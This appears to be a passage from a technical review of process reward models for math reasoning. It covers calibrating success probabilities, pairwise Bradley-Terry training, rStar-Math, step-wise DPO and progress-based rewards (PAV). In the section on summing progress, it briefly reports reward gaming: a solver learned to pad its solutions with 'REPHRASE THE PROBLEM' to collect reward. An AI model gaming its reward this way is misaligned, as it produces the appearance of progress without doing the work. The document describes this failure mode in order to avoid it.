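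The system can then use the whole distribution of p to set the budget, choosing the smallest N for which the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N is at least C. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.17, perhaps because the engineer does not know which of two solvers will continue. Putting the average probability, 0.385, into the simple formula with C = 0.95 gives seven attempts, but the average chance of success with seven attempts is only 86 percent. Averaging the chance of success over both values of p gives 13 attempts.

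In their tests with the Qwen PRM, optimal transport reduced the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted and measured success rates, by an average of 44 percent on MATH500 and 66 percent on AIME. Their version of quantile regression reduced it by 25 and 47 percent. The MATH500 figures include problems used in training, so AIME is the better test.

The comparison does not show that optimal transport beats the method of Park and colleagues, because the newer study's version of quantile regression adds a single layer to stored PRM states, while Park and colleagues fine-tuned parts of the PRM itself. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, Park and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.07 after fine-tuning, and the newer study reported 0.29 for optimal transport. These figures are not directly comparable because the two studies also report different scores before correction. Ma, Hadfield-Menell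 and Greenewald add that their method cannot recover useful estimates from a PRM with unreliable scores and is sensitive to differences between training and test problems.

### The cost of a new solver

Both methods need fresh rollouts for each solver. Park and colleagues start with 4,000 solutions, about 1 percent as many as Wang and colleagues labelled to train their PRM. But at 20 steps per solution, which Park and colleagues call typical, eight rollouts from every prefix come to about 640,000. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, the corrected budget saves about 49 attempts per problem compared with always making 64. The attempts saved would equal the rollouts used after about 13,000 problems, and the computation would break even sooner because rollouts from late prefixes are shorter than full attempts. On AIME, the budget saves at most about six attempts per problem, so breaking even would take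 more than 100,000 problems.

The compute spent on rollouts is easier to justify for a solver that stays in use unchanged. The chance of success also depends on the solver's sampling settings, so changing them may require new rollouts too. During reinforcement learning, every update changes the solver and its chances of success.

Labels can be produced with less computation, but they may not measure a model's chance of success. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how much a step raises a model's probability for the known right answer relative to wrong ones. Compared with eight rollouts per step, this cut labelling time by 84 percent and the amount of generated text by 98 percent, and the resulting PRM did better on tests of step quality. But the rescaled labels are not success probabilities, so an engineer cannot use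 them in the budget formula, and they still depend on the model that supplies the probabilities.

*V0* avoids retraining because an engineer only has to update the record of the solver's past results. However, the value model may learn to estimate only the solver's general strength from that record, without accounting for how well the solver can handle the particular problem. It would then predict about the same chance of success for easy and hard problems.

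## The view that steps should be compared with each other

On the comparison view, a judge only has to identify the better of two steps that follow the same prefix. A solver choosing between sub-questions A and B only needs to know which gives it the better chance of success. It would need the probability of success itself to set a budget.

Comparing steps with each other removes the need for a common scale. One annotator's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, and an annotator may become stricter over a week of labelling, but neither matters if every judgement compares two steps. Comparisons also suit sub-questions, since one can be more useful than another.

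Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *rStar-Math* that even experts struggle to score individual steps precisely and consistently. For example, it is hard to say which of several correct steps is best and which is second-best. This difficulty affects fine comparisons as much as scores, so it mainly supports comparing clearly good steps with clearly bad ones.

Rollout counts show the same pattern. Solver S's chances are 0.90 after A and 0.60 after B. With eight rollouts after each step, the counts put the two steps in the wrong order about 4 percent of the time and tie about 8 percent of the time. If the chances were 0.60 and 0.55, the order would be wrong about 32 percent of the time.

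### The Bradley-Terry model

Researchers usually turn comparisons into scores with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each step a score r, and the probability that step a beats step b after prefix s is

P(a over b) = σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two steps with equal scores each have a probability of one half of winning the comparison. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring step a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives it 0.88. To train a PRM on a comparison that step a won, engineers minimise −log σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)). The PRM still takes one step at a time and outputs one number, so it can score a single step after training.

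These numbers have no fixed zero point. Suppose we add any amount c(s) to the score of every step that follows s. Then

[r(s, a) + c(s)] − [r(s, b) + c(s)] = r(s, a) − r(s, b).

Adding a constant c(s) to the score of every step that follows a prefix s doesn't change the difference between any two of those scores, so the probability and the training loss stay the same. Comparisons between steps after s therefore can't determine c(s), however many a researcher collects. Since c(s) may vary from prefix to prefix, a score of 3 could belong to a promising step after one prefix and a hopeless one after another.

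### Which differences between solvers cancel out

The same algebra shows which differences between solvers a comparison can ignore. For this, it helps to express a success probability Q as log-odds, L = log(Q/(1 − Q)), which is 0 when Q is one half. Suppose a solver makes one attempt after a and one after b, and exactly one of them reaches the right answer. The probability that the successful attempt followed a is

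Q(a)(1 − Q(b)) / [Q(a)(1 − Q(b)) + Q(b)(1 − Q(a))] = σ(L(a) − L(b)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with log-odds as the scores. For the three solvers in the coin problem, it gives the following values.

| Solver | Log-odds after A | Log-odds after B | Gap, A minus B | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2.20 | 0.41 | 1.79 | 0.86 |
| W | 0.20 | −1.59 | 1.79 | 0.86 |
| C | −0.85 | 0.00 | −0.85 | 0.30 |

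S's log-odds are about 2.0 higher than W's after either sub-question. That difference acts like c(s) and cancels when the two sub-questions are compared, so comparisons made for S are also right for W, and a PRM trained on them does not need information about which of the two will continue. The cancellation is exact only in log-odds. In probabilities, A's lead over B is 0.30 for S and 0.38 for W.

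Solvers' log-odds can also differ by a positive factor. If solver H has half the log-odds of S, its success probabilities are 0.75 after A and 0.55 after B. A is still better, but P(A over B) falls from 0.86 to 0.71. Comparisons made for S would therefore identify the better step for H but overstate its advantage.

For Solver C, B is better than A, because C's strength depends on the kind of step. Adding the same constant to both scores or multiplying them by a positive factor cannot turn a gap of 1.79 into one of −0.85. If a PRM learned from equally many comparisons for S, W and C without knowing which was which, A would win 67 percent of them. The PRM would learn a gap of about 0.71, which is too small for S and W and has the wrong sign for C. Like a success probability, "A is better than B" is therefore incomplete without naming the solver, unless the solvers in question are known to agree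 on the order.

### Where the pairs come from

In *PSPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) object that ordinary step annotation produces no pairs to compare. An annotator reads one solution and marks each step −1, 0 or 1, so no two of the marked steps are alternatives to each other. Li and colleagues therefore train their PRM to classify steps and use the probability of the positive label as the score.

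The objection holds for labels collected this way, but researchers can collect labels differently. In an early phase of PRM800K, people rated several candidate next steps at a time, which yields pairs. Tree search produces pairs without annotators. It extends a prefix in several ways, follows the branches to final answers and keeps a running value for each step. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) forms one pair at each depth of the tree from the highest-valued and lowest-valued candidates.

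The same search data can also serve as ordinary scores. *o1-Coder* (2024), which deals with computer code, describes both options. A PRM can learn each step's value directly, or it can use the Bradley-Terry loss to learn which of two alternatives had the higher value. *MASPRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for groups of cooperating models, notes that the number of pairs to compare can grow with the square of the number of alternatives, and that many pairs are near-duplicates that differ only in details such as formatting. It keeps at most eight pairs per tree.

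Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, use ordinary labels to compare steps. Their method, PQM, ranks the steps within one solution. They define a step's value as an ideal solver's log-odds of success and assume that this solver is much more likely to continue correctly from a correct prefix than to go wrong. Each correct step then raises the value, because the solver can no longer go wrong at that point. The first wrong step takes the value far below its starting point, and later wrong steps lower it further.

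To check this order, Li and Li used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal solver and ran 32 rollouts from each step of 256 solutions. Success rates were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. However, these steps follow different prefixes, so c(s) does not cancel between them. PQM's loss sets the value at the start of every problem to 0, which corresponds to a success probability of 0.5 regardless of the problem's difficulty.

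Li and Li trained PQM on the labels from *Math-Shepherd* and compared it with a PRM trained as a classifier on the same labels. When choosing among 128 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, PQM got 51.4 percent of MATH500 right and the classifier got 39.8 percent. For two weaker solvers, PQM's best results were 44.6 percent, against 42.0 for the classifier, and 39.0 percent, against 37.0.

These results depend on the margin, a setting in the loss that enforces a large gap between correct and wrong steps. With the margin that worked best for the Llama solver, PQM did slightly worse than the classifier for both weaker solvers. With no margin and a slightly smaller training set, PQM scored 46.6 percent for the Llama solver but only 36.4 and 28.0 percent for the others. Training PQM on the order of the steps was not enough, and the loss also had to reflect that the gap between correct and wrong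 steps is much larger than the gaps among correct ones.

### Using rollout values only to choose the pairs

Guan and colleagues, at Microsoft Research Asia, compare only steps that follow the same earlier steps. Their solver writes each step in words and in Python code, and the search discards steps whose code fails to run. A rollout that reaches the right answer adds 1 to the running total of every step on its path, and one that reaches a wrong answer subtracts 1. For most of the training data, the researchers ran at least 16 rollouts per problem.

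From the candidate steps that follow each prefix, rStar-Math selects the two with the highest values and the two with the lowest. The high-valued steps must have led to right answers and the low-valued steps to wrong ones. Pairing each good step with each bad one gives four pairs, which are used to train a process preference model (PPM) with the Bradley-Terry loss. For the last step, the pairs consist of whole solutions, because the same reasoning rarely leads to two different final answers.

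The exact values are used only to choose the pairs. If the search overrates a good step by 0.2, the pair stays the same as long as the step is still among the top two. However, the pairs don't record how much better one step is than the other. The higher-valued step is always labelled as better, so the loss keeps falling as the difference between the scores grows. In *rStar-Math* the PPM's scores must lie between −1 and 1, which limits the difference to 2 and the predicted probability to 88 percent. The differences are therefore not estimates of gaps in log-odds such as the 1.79 for S and W. Li and colleagues raise a related concern, citing Azar and colleagues, that converting preferences into scores through the Bradley-Terry model can lead to overfitting.

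To test the pairwise method, Guan and colleagues trained a second PRM to predict the search values themselves, by minimising squared error. Both models guided the same 7-billion-parameter solver in the same kind of tree search. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test set | PRM trained on values | PPM trained on pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 1.2 |
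| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 2.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.9 | 65.3 | 2.4 |
| College Math | 57.6 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 95.0 | 0.4 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 |

The PPM did better on all seven sets, but by small amounts. The difference is one problem out of 30 on AIME and six out of 500 on MATH500. The PPM was also trained on only the best and worst candidates after each prefix, whereas the other model was trained to predict a value for every step in its training solutions, including middling ones. Some of the PPM's advantage may come from leaving out the doubtful steps, which an engineer could also do when training on values.

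Bad rollout values can also make pairs less reliable. With the solver held fixed, the PPM from the first round of training reached 75.2 percent on MATH500 and the PPM from the second round reached 84.1 percent. Guan and colleagues attribute the lower score to the first round's search, which used only eight rollouts per problem and gave unreliable values. But the first-round pairs also came from a different solver, with 236 billion parameters, which may explain part of the gap.

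The final PPM also guided three other solvers, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On their own, they solved 68.0 to 74.8 percent of MATH500, and with the PPM they solved 85.4 to 88.2 percent. Level disagreement would produce this result, since the same comparisons would suit all three solvers. However, the researchers had fine-tuned all three on solutions from the first solver's search, which may have given them similar strengths. Final accuracy also doesn't show whether the solvers would rank the same steps alike.

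### Training the solver on comparisons

Comparisons can also train a solver without a separate PRM. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the solver's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry model by setting

r(s, a) = β log[π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)],

where π is the probability that the solver writes a after s, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training, and β controls how far the solver may move from that copy. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss then makes the better step more likely relative to the worse one. DPO originally compared whole answers. Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies it to individual steps.

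Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model write the steps, judge them and learn from its own judgements. They first used pairs of steps from a tree search to teach it to judge. A PRM trained on PRM800K picked the best and worst candidates, and OpenAI's o1 compared the two and explained its verdict. The researchers kept a pair only if o1 agreed with the PRM and gave the same verdict when the steps were swapped. This left about 4,700 examples, and they used 500 of them for testing.

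The trained model then solves new problems in the following way:

1. It writes six candidates for the next step.
2. It compares the candidates in pairs, and each candidate's score is the number of others it beats.
3. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step of the solution. Together with the candidate with the fewest wins, it forms a training pair.
4. If all six have the same number of wins, the system discards the previous step and goes back.

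The researchers run three rounds of collecting pairs and training the model on them with step-wise DPO. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 51.3 to 55.7 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9 to 60.6 percent for a 72-billion-parameter model. With a rival method, in which the model scored its own whole solutions and learned from those scores, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 51.9 to 53.1 percent and the larger model's fell from 57.1 to 55.8 percent.

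The averages make the gain look larger than it is. For the 72-billion-parameter model, about four fifths of the improvement comes from AIME and AMC, where it solved eight more problems in total. Its gains on the four other sets were between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points. Also, one method compares steps while the other scores whole solutions, so the improvement could come from judging smaller pieces of text rather than from comparing them.

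The same problem affects a test of GPT-4o as a judge, which Zhang and colleagues use to justify comparisons. When GPT-4o compared two steps, its consistency was 0.84 and its agreement with people was 0.88, but when it scored whole solutions, the figures were 0.72 and 0.32. Steps are shorter than whole solutions, and judges also agree by chance more often when they choose between two options than when they choose from a longer scale.

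Initial training raised the rate at which the 72-billion-parameter model chose the right step from 73.4 to 95.6 percent on the 500 test pairs. o1 and the PRM had already agreed on these pairs, so probably few of them were hard to judge. *ProRAG* (2026), which trains a PRM for models that look up documents while reasoning, reports that GPT-4o agreed with people on 96 percent of step pairs. That check covered only 50 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 87 to 99 percent.

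The judges in both studies also learned or applied a general standard. In *ProRAG*, GPT-4o had to prefer the logically valid step, and the judge of Zhang and colleagues derives from human correctness labels. Neither judge estimates which step would help a particular solver more. Steps can be compared on correctness or on success probability, and comparing them on correctness helps no more than a correctness label in choosing between sub-questions A and B.

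### Order effects, cycles and cost

A judge that reads two steps together may show position bias, favouring the first or the second regardless of quality. Asking for each verdict twice, with the steps in both orders, exposes this bias but doubles the number of calls. Researchers can then discard the pairs with conflicting verdicts, as Zhang and colleagues did with verdicts from o1. This makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it probably removes the closest pairs, where a solver choosing between good alternatives would most need guidance.

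Verdicts can also form a cycle, in which the judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. No Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this, because r(a) > r(b) and r(b) > r(c) imply r(a) > r(c). Counting wins doesn't help either if these are the only candidates, since each wins once. *Empirical-MCTS* (2026) treats such cycles as an inherent weakness of pairwise judgements by language models. It addresses them by mixing the Bradley-Terry probability from a single comparison with a Borda count, which ranks each candidate by its results against all the others. The mixture always gives a ranking, even when the judge has no consistent preference.

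Cycles can also arise when every solver has a consistent order. Suppose the best-to-worst order is a, b, c for one solver, b, c, a for a second and c, a, b for a third. Two of the three do better after a than after b, two do better after b than after c, and two do better after c than after a. If a dataset pools their comparisons, the majority verdicts form a cycle. Success probabilities for a single solver can't form a cycle, because numbers have an order. A cycle in pooled data may therefore be a sign of order disagreement rather than a careless judge.

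Another drawback is the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair among k candidates takes k(k − 1)/2 verdicts, which is 15 for the six candidates of Zhang and colleagues, or 30 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. In tests, Guan and colleagues' search generates 32 candidates per step, which would require 496 verdicts. A knockout tournament would need only 31, but if the judge's preferences form cycles, the winner depends on how the candidates are paired. This drawback applies only to judges that read two steps together. The PPM learned from pairs but scores each of the 32 candidates once.

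### Comparing whole responses

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found that judges did better when they read one response at a time instead of two. They studied training data for general assistants, so the judge rated whole responses to instructions, not reasoning steps. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated four responses to each instruction from 0 to 9, either one or two at a time. When it read two at a time, the researchers averaged the ratings over both orders to reduce position bias. They then used the ratings to build preference pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO.

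The model averaged 34.0 on five benchmarks before this training. Its average rose to 43.5 when the judge rated responses one at a time and to 41.5 when it rated them two at a time. Adding explanations or guidelines to the two-at-a-time prompt changed the result little, and detailed guidelines for each task lowered it to 40.3. He and colleagues suggest that reading two responses at once overloads the judge.

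This result weakens the claim that comparing responses is easier for judges than scoring them. However, the experiment did not test simple verdicts about which response is better, because the judge that saw two responses at a time also rated them. The result is about how to question a judge, and it doesn't count against training on comparisons, since every model in the experiment was trained on pairs.

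*AIR* also shows that numerical scores, which comparisons leave out, help in choosing training pairs. The best pairs had two good responses, each rated 8 or higher, or a moderate gap of 2 or 3 points. A researcher with only a list of winners and losers could not select such pairs. Guan and colleagues instead chose pairs with the largest gaps they could find, but they also needed values from the search to do so.

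The findings of He and colleagues may not carry over to steps. Two long responses can differ in tone, content and accuracy, whereas two candidate next steps share a prefix and may differ in only one line. Zhang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o points the other way, but it compared steps and scored whole solutions. Settling the question would require the same judge to both score and compare the same steps.

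## The view that a step should be scored by the progress it makes

Comparisons between steps leave the scores without a zero point. Progress supplies one by comparing a step with the position before it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q is the reference model's chance of success after the step, and V is its chance before the step. A positive score means the step is better than that model's average next step.

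Progress is the probability of success after a step minus the probability before it, so a step gets no credit for earlier work. If a prefix has nearly solved the problem, a poor next step can still leave a high probability of success, but its progress will be negative. But the starting probability still limits how much progress a step can make. A model with a 0.95 chance of success can gain at most 0.05 from the next step, while one with a 0.10 chance can gain up to 0.90.

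### How progress adds up over a solution

The success probability after one step is also the probability before the next. When we add up the progress of all H steps, each intermediate value therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(Q₁ − V₀) + (Q₂ − Q₁) + … + (Q_H − Q_{H−1}) = Q_H − V₀.

This is a telescoping sum. The solution is complete after the last step, so Q_H is then 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

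Suppose S and W, two of the invented solvers from the coin problem, are reference models for the same three-step solution to another problem. The solution ends in the right answer.

| Reference model | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Progress of each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | +0.40, −0.30, +0.40 | 0.50 |
| W | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | +0.10, −0.15, +0.95 | 0.90 |

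Each sum is 1 minus the starting value. Any solution with a wrong answer would get −0.50 from S and −0.10 from W, whatever its steps. With either model, a right solution scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one, so S and W rank finished solutions to this problem the same way and differ only in how they divide the credit among the steps.

The sums of progress scores aren't comparable across problems, because a right answer gets a higher total on a problem that the reference model usually fails. This doesn't matter when a solver chooses among solutions to one problem, since they all have the same starting value.

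Summing success probabilities instead can score a wrong solution above a correct one. With S as the reference model, the correct solution in the table gets 0.90 + 0.60 + 1 = 2.50. A solution that restates the problem six times and then gives a wrong answer gets 3.00 if S's chance of success stays at 0.50 throughout the restatements. Its summed progress is −0.50, because the restatements add nothing and the wrong answer lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.

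Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a solver with rewards that included a strong reference model's success probability. In several training runs, the solver learned to begin its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a failure that rewarding progress avoided. Some of these solutions still reached the right answer, such as 5n + 10 for the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n, but another miscounted the four-person committees that a club of 25 could form.

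### Why any reference model gives a valid reward

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of the telescoping result. Let J(M) be the average reward of solver M, which here is its rate of right answers. If M's total reward is instead the sum of its steps' progress under reference model R, its average becomes

J(M) − J(R).

J(R) does not depend on M, so the solver that makes the most progress on average also gets the most answers right. This holds for any reference model, even one that nearly always fails. It also holds when the effects of a step are partly random, as with an agent's actions, because the terms still cancel on average.

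Success probabilities have no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues give a counterexample with two successive choices. The first leads to position b or c, and the second ends the task with a reward. The reference model goes to b and would make the worse choice at either position, so its expected reward is 0 from b and 1/2 from c. The table shows what each route earns under three ways of rewarding it.

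| Route | True reward | Summed values | Summed progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, better choice | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| b, worse choice | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| c, better choice | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| c, worse choice | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A solver that maximises the summed values goes to c and earns 2/3, although going to b would have earned 1. Summed progress matches the true reward on every route, because this reference model's own reward is 0. No step in this example repeats anything, so summing success probabilities can fail even without restatements.

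Jia and colleagues conclude that using success probabilities as rewards is theoretically incorrect. Their objection applies when the probabilities are added up over a solution. If a solver instead only chooses between steps that follow the same prefix, V(s) is the same for all of them, so success probability and progress rank them in the same order.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used success probabilities in this way to train a 3-billion-parameter agent for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The PRM ranked pairs of responses, and the agent learned from the rankings. Before each further round, Choudhury trained a new PRM on the updated agent's attempts. The agent's success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9 to 88.1 percent in three rounds. Re-estimating the values would also fix the problem in the counterexample. Once the solver has learned the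 better choice at b, the new value of b is 1, and the next update favours going to b.

The guarantee for progress is exact only when the scores are exact. For approximate scores, Jia and colleagues bound the loss in terms of the number of steps, the scoring error and how well the training data cover the steps a solver might write. Their proof implies a bound of 2 for a typical scoring error of 0.1 over ten steps, even with the best possible coverage. Since a success rate can't fall by more than 1, the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss in this case.

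Jia and colleagues also ask whether step labels are needed. Their method takes complete solutions with one total reward each and finds step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. Any training method that expects step rewards can then use them. They show that the data needed exceeds what true step rewards would require by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps, H. In one comparison the factor is H³, or 1,000 for ten steps, but this compares upper limits on the data needed, so the real difference may be smaller.

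The result assumes that the solver that produced the data wrote every relevant step often enough. Formally, the assumption limits how much more often a new solver reaches any given step than the original solver did. This condition is hard to meet for language models, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, because the prefix contains everything written so far. If the new solver is twice as likely as the original to write each of ten steps, it is 1,024 times as likely to reach the end of that solution. The same problem applies to step labels, so the result shows that the two kinds of data have similar limits, not that either is sufficient.

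### Process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues, at Google and Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in October 2024 that step rewards should measure progress under a model other than the solver. They call a PRM that predicts this progress a process advantage verifier (PAV). It does not replace the solver's own success probability but adds to it:

score = Q(s, a; M) + α · A(s, a; R).

M is the solver, R is the reference model, and α sets the weight of progress.

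The argument for scoring progress begins with beam search, which keeps only a limited number of partial solutions. If the best continuation of one partial solution lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and the best continuation of another raises its chance by 0.20, a search guided by success probability can still keep the first and drop the second, because the first had a higher chance of success to begin with.

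The choice of α can change which solution scores higher. Suppose the first solution falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second rises from 0.25 to 0.45, with the solver as its own reference model. Their scores are 0.54 and 0.49 when α is 0.2, but 0.525 and 0.55 when α is 0.5. Setlur and colleagues used 0.5 for their two smaller solvers and 0.2 for the largest.

If the solver had to finish one of these solutions without further search, the first would still be the better choice. The reason to keep the second is that it leaves a different approach available in later rounds. In the paper's tests, search with progress scores produced at least one correct solution among the candidates more often than search on success probability alone.

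In reinforcement learning, rewarding progress can give credit to good steps within failed solutions. Suppose the first step raises S's chance of reaching the right answer from 0.50 to 0.90, the second lowers it to 0.60, and the third gives a wrong answer. A reward for the final answer counts against all three steps equally, but a progress reward with S as the reference model still gives the first step +0.40. The solver becomes more likely to write that step again, and may do better from there.

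Scoring steps by the solver's own progress would add no new information to this training. If the solver M is its own reference model, the score is (1 + α)Q(s, a; M) − αV(s; M). The V term is the same for every step after s, so it does not affect the average update. The average update is therefore the usual one from final answers, larger by a factor of 1 + α.

### Choosing a reference model

Measuring progress with a very strong reference model is not much better than measuring it with the solver itself. If the reference model succeeds from almost any prefix, the progress it measures is close to zero after good and bad steps alike. A very weak one has the same problem because it fails from almost any prefix. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for a reference model that clearly separates the solver's candidate steps but does not rank them too differently from the way the solver does.

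In the theorem that formalizes this, the gain from one training update depends on the variance of the reference model's progress across the solver's steps and on the average product of the reference model's progress and the solver's own. That average is positive when the two tend to agree. However, the proof contains sign errors, so the guarantee may not hold as stated.

A direct calculation from the same update rule gives a more cautious result. For a small learning rate γ, and with later steps unchanged, the gain at one prefix is approximately

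γ · average of [A(M)² + α · A(M) · A(R)],

where the average is over the steps that the solver might write. The reference model appears only in the product, so a wide spread in its scores helps only if they agree with the solver's on balance.

The coin problem shows the difference. Suppose again that each solver would choose sub-questions A and B equally often. A's progress is then +0.15 for S, +0.19 for W and −0.10 for C, and B's values are the same with the signs reversed. The table sets α to 1 and leaves out γ.

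| Solver in training | Reference model | Solver's part | Reference model's part | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | a model that always succeeds | 0.036 | 0 | 0.036 |
| W | S | 0.036 | +0.029 | 0.065 |
| W | C | 0.036 | −0.019 | 0.017 |
| C | S | 0.010 | −0.015 | −0.005 |

Using S as the reference model nearly doubles W's gain, while using a model that always succeeds leaves the gain unchanged. With S as the reference model, C learns to favour A, which lowers C's chance of success. By the same calculation, a good reference model at first barely changes the success rate of a solver that nearly always fails, because such a solver makes almost no progress of its own after any step. The solver benefits only if it later learns to continue from the steps that the reference model favours.

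Setlur and colleagues suggest a convenient reference model made from the solver itself. It makes K attempts from a prefix and counts as successful if at least one is right, so its success probability is

1 − (1 − Q)^K.

Suppose the solver's chance is 0.05 after one step and 0.20 after another.

| K | After the weaker step | After the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
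| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

With four attempts the gap between the two steps is nearly three times as wide as with one, but with 32 attempts the reference model usually succeeds at least once from either step and the gap narrows again. The best number of attempts, K, depends on the reference model. If its chances of success on a single attempt were 0.60 and 0.80, the gap would shrink from 0.20 with one attempt to 0.02 with four.

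The success probability of this kind of reference model always rises with Q, so the model ranks any two steps in the same order as the solver and adds no information about the order of steps after a shared prefix. It can only change how strongly training favours one step over another, and how beam search ranks steps that follow different prefixes. It needs no extra rollouts, because engineers can apply the formula to their estimate of Q.

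### Why the choice matters if every reference model is valid

Jia and colleagues prove that any reference model works, while Setlur and colleagues find that most do not help. The two results are compatible because they use progress differently. Jia and colleagues add up the progress over a whole solution, so the credit for a step also depends on the steps that follow it. In the update used by Setlur and colleagues, each step gets credit only for its own progress under the reference model.

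Solver C is again the example, with S as the reference model. C succeeds with probability 0.30 after A and 0.50 after B, while S succeeds with probability 0.90 after A and 0.60 after B. Choosing A earns +0.15 immediately. C's later steps then take S's success probability from 0.90 to a final result that averages 0.30, a loss of 0.60, so the total is −0.45. Choosing B earns −0.15 immediately and loses another 0.10 later, so the total is −0.25. B's total is higher by 0.20, which is exactly the difference between C's own success probabilities, because S's probabilities cancel out within each total.

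If each step gets only its own progress, the later losses don't count against A. With α set to 1, A scores 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 and B scores 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35, so the update favours the wrong sub-question for C.

If the scores are exact and the whole sum is used, the reference model does not change which solver is best. But training uses a limited number of solutions, and if few of them succeed, the final results give little guidance about individual steps. Immediate progress can provide that guidance sooner, and how much it provides depends on the reference model.

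Setlur and colleagues tested this in an artificial task, where they could calculate success probabilities almost exactly. The solver wrote ten symbols and got a reward only if they contained a hidden sequence of five in the right order. The reference model's strength was a number that set how strongly it favoured the correct next symbol. With a reference model of strength 10, a solver that began at about strength 5 reached perfect accuracy in 350 training updates. Training on the final result alone was ineffective. Only reference models with strengths between 8 and 15 helped, since the others made almost no progress after most steps. The choice of reference model therefore affected the speed of learning even when the step scores had no errors.

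### Results with Gemma models

For their main tests, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH problems and used them as solvers. The PAVs were 9-billion-parameter models trained on success rates from more than 300,000 prefixes per solver, with about 20 rollouts from each prefix.

Beam search with a PAV was at least 8 percent more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. It also saved computing time, by a factor of 1.5 to 5 according to the paper's abstract, but by a factor of 10 for the two smaller solvers and 5 for the largest according to the results section.

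That comparison changes both the search method and the scores, so a comparison with beam search on success probability alone is more informative. With the 9-billion-parameter solver, the PAV matched that search in about an eighth of the computing time. When the PAV only chose among 128 finished solutions, its advantage over the outcome reward model was about 4 percent.

The tests of reference models broadly agree with the theory. For the 2-billion-parameter solver, the version with four attempts worked better than those with two or 32. The researchers also used the three Gemma models as references for one another. The 9-billion-parameter model was the best reference for the 2-billion-parameter solver and also for the stronger 27-billion-parameter solver. The 27-billion-parameter model was the best reference for the 9-billion-parameter solver.

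This last result shows that a useful reference model need not be stronger than the solver. But the 27-billion-parameter alternative was the solver itself, and no stronger model was available for comparison. The PAVs were also 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, and a similar model's progress may have been easier for them to predict.

Another test suggests that part of the benefit came from compensating for errors in the PRM. Setlur and colleagues tried to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be right, and adding progress to the estimated success probability improved the predictions. It could not have improved an exact success probability, which is already the best prediction possible from a partial solution.

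Reinforcement learning with PAV rewards produced larger gains than the 1 to 2 percent over outcome rewards that earlier work with automatically labelled PRMs had reported. The 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter solvers both did more than 7 percent better than with outcome rewards alone, and they reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training updates. Compared with the models before this training, accuracy improved by 11 percent for the smaller solver and 15 percent for the larger one.

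The 2-billion-parameter model was the better of two reference models for both solvers. The solvers soon became stronger than either reference model, yet the unchanged PAVs continued to help. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the reference model during training would help further, but they did not test this. They also leave open how to choose a good reference model for a solver that keeps changing.

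PAV training also preserved more variety in the solutions. After PAV training, the smallest solver was more likely to produce a right answer among up to 128 samples than after training on outcome rewards. With 64 or more samples, the solver trained on outcome rewards did worse than the original fine-tuned model, perhaps because its attempts had become too similar.

### A later test of progress labels

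In 2026, Lee and colleagues compared ordinary rollout labels with progress labels on the same 80,000 solutions. They estimated the success probabilities with eight rollouts per step from an 8-billion-parameter model. For the progress labels, they added the change in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's success rate, measured with four rollouts. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels.

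| Test | Success probability | Success probability plus progress |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average F1 | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| PRMBench, overall score | 38.8 | 49.6 |
| MATH500, best-of-8, percent correct | 45.4 | 47.2 |
| Correct step scored above a wrong one, share of pairs | 0.759 | 0.757 |
| Text generated for labelling, relative amount | 1.00 | 2.38 |

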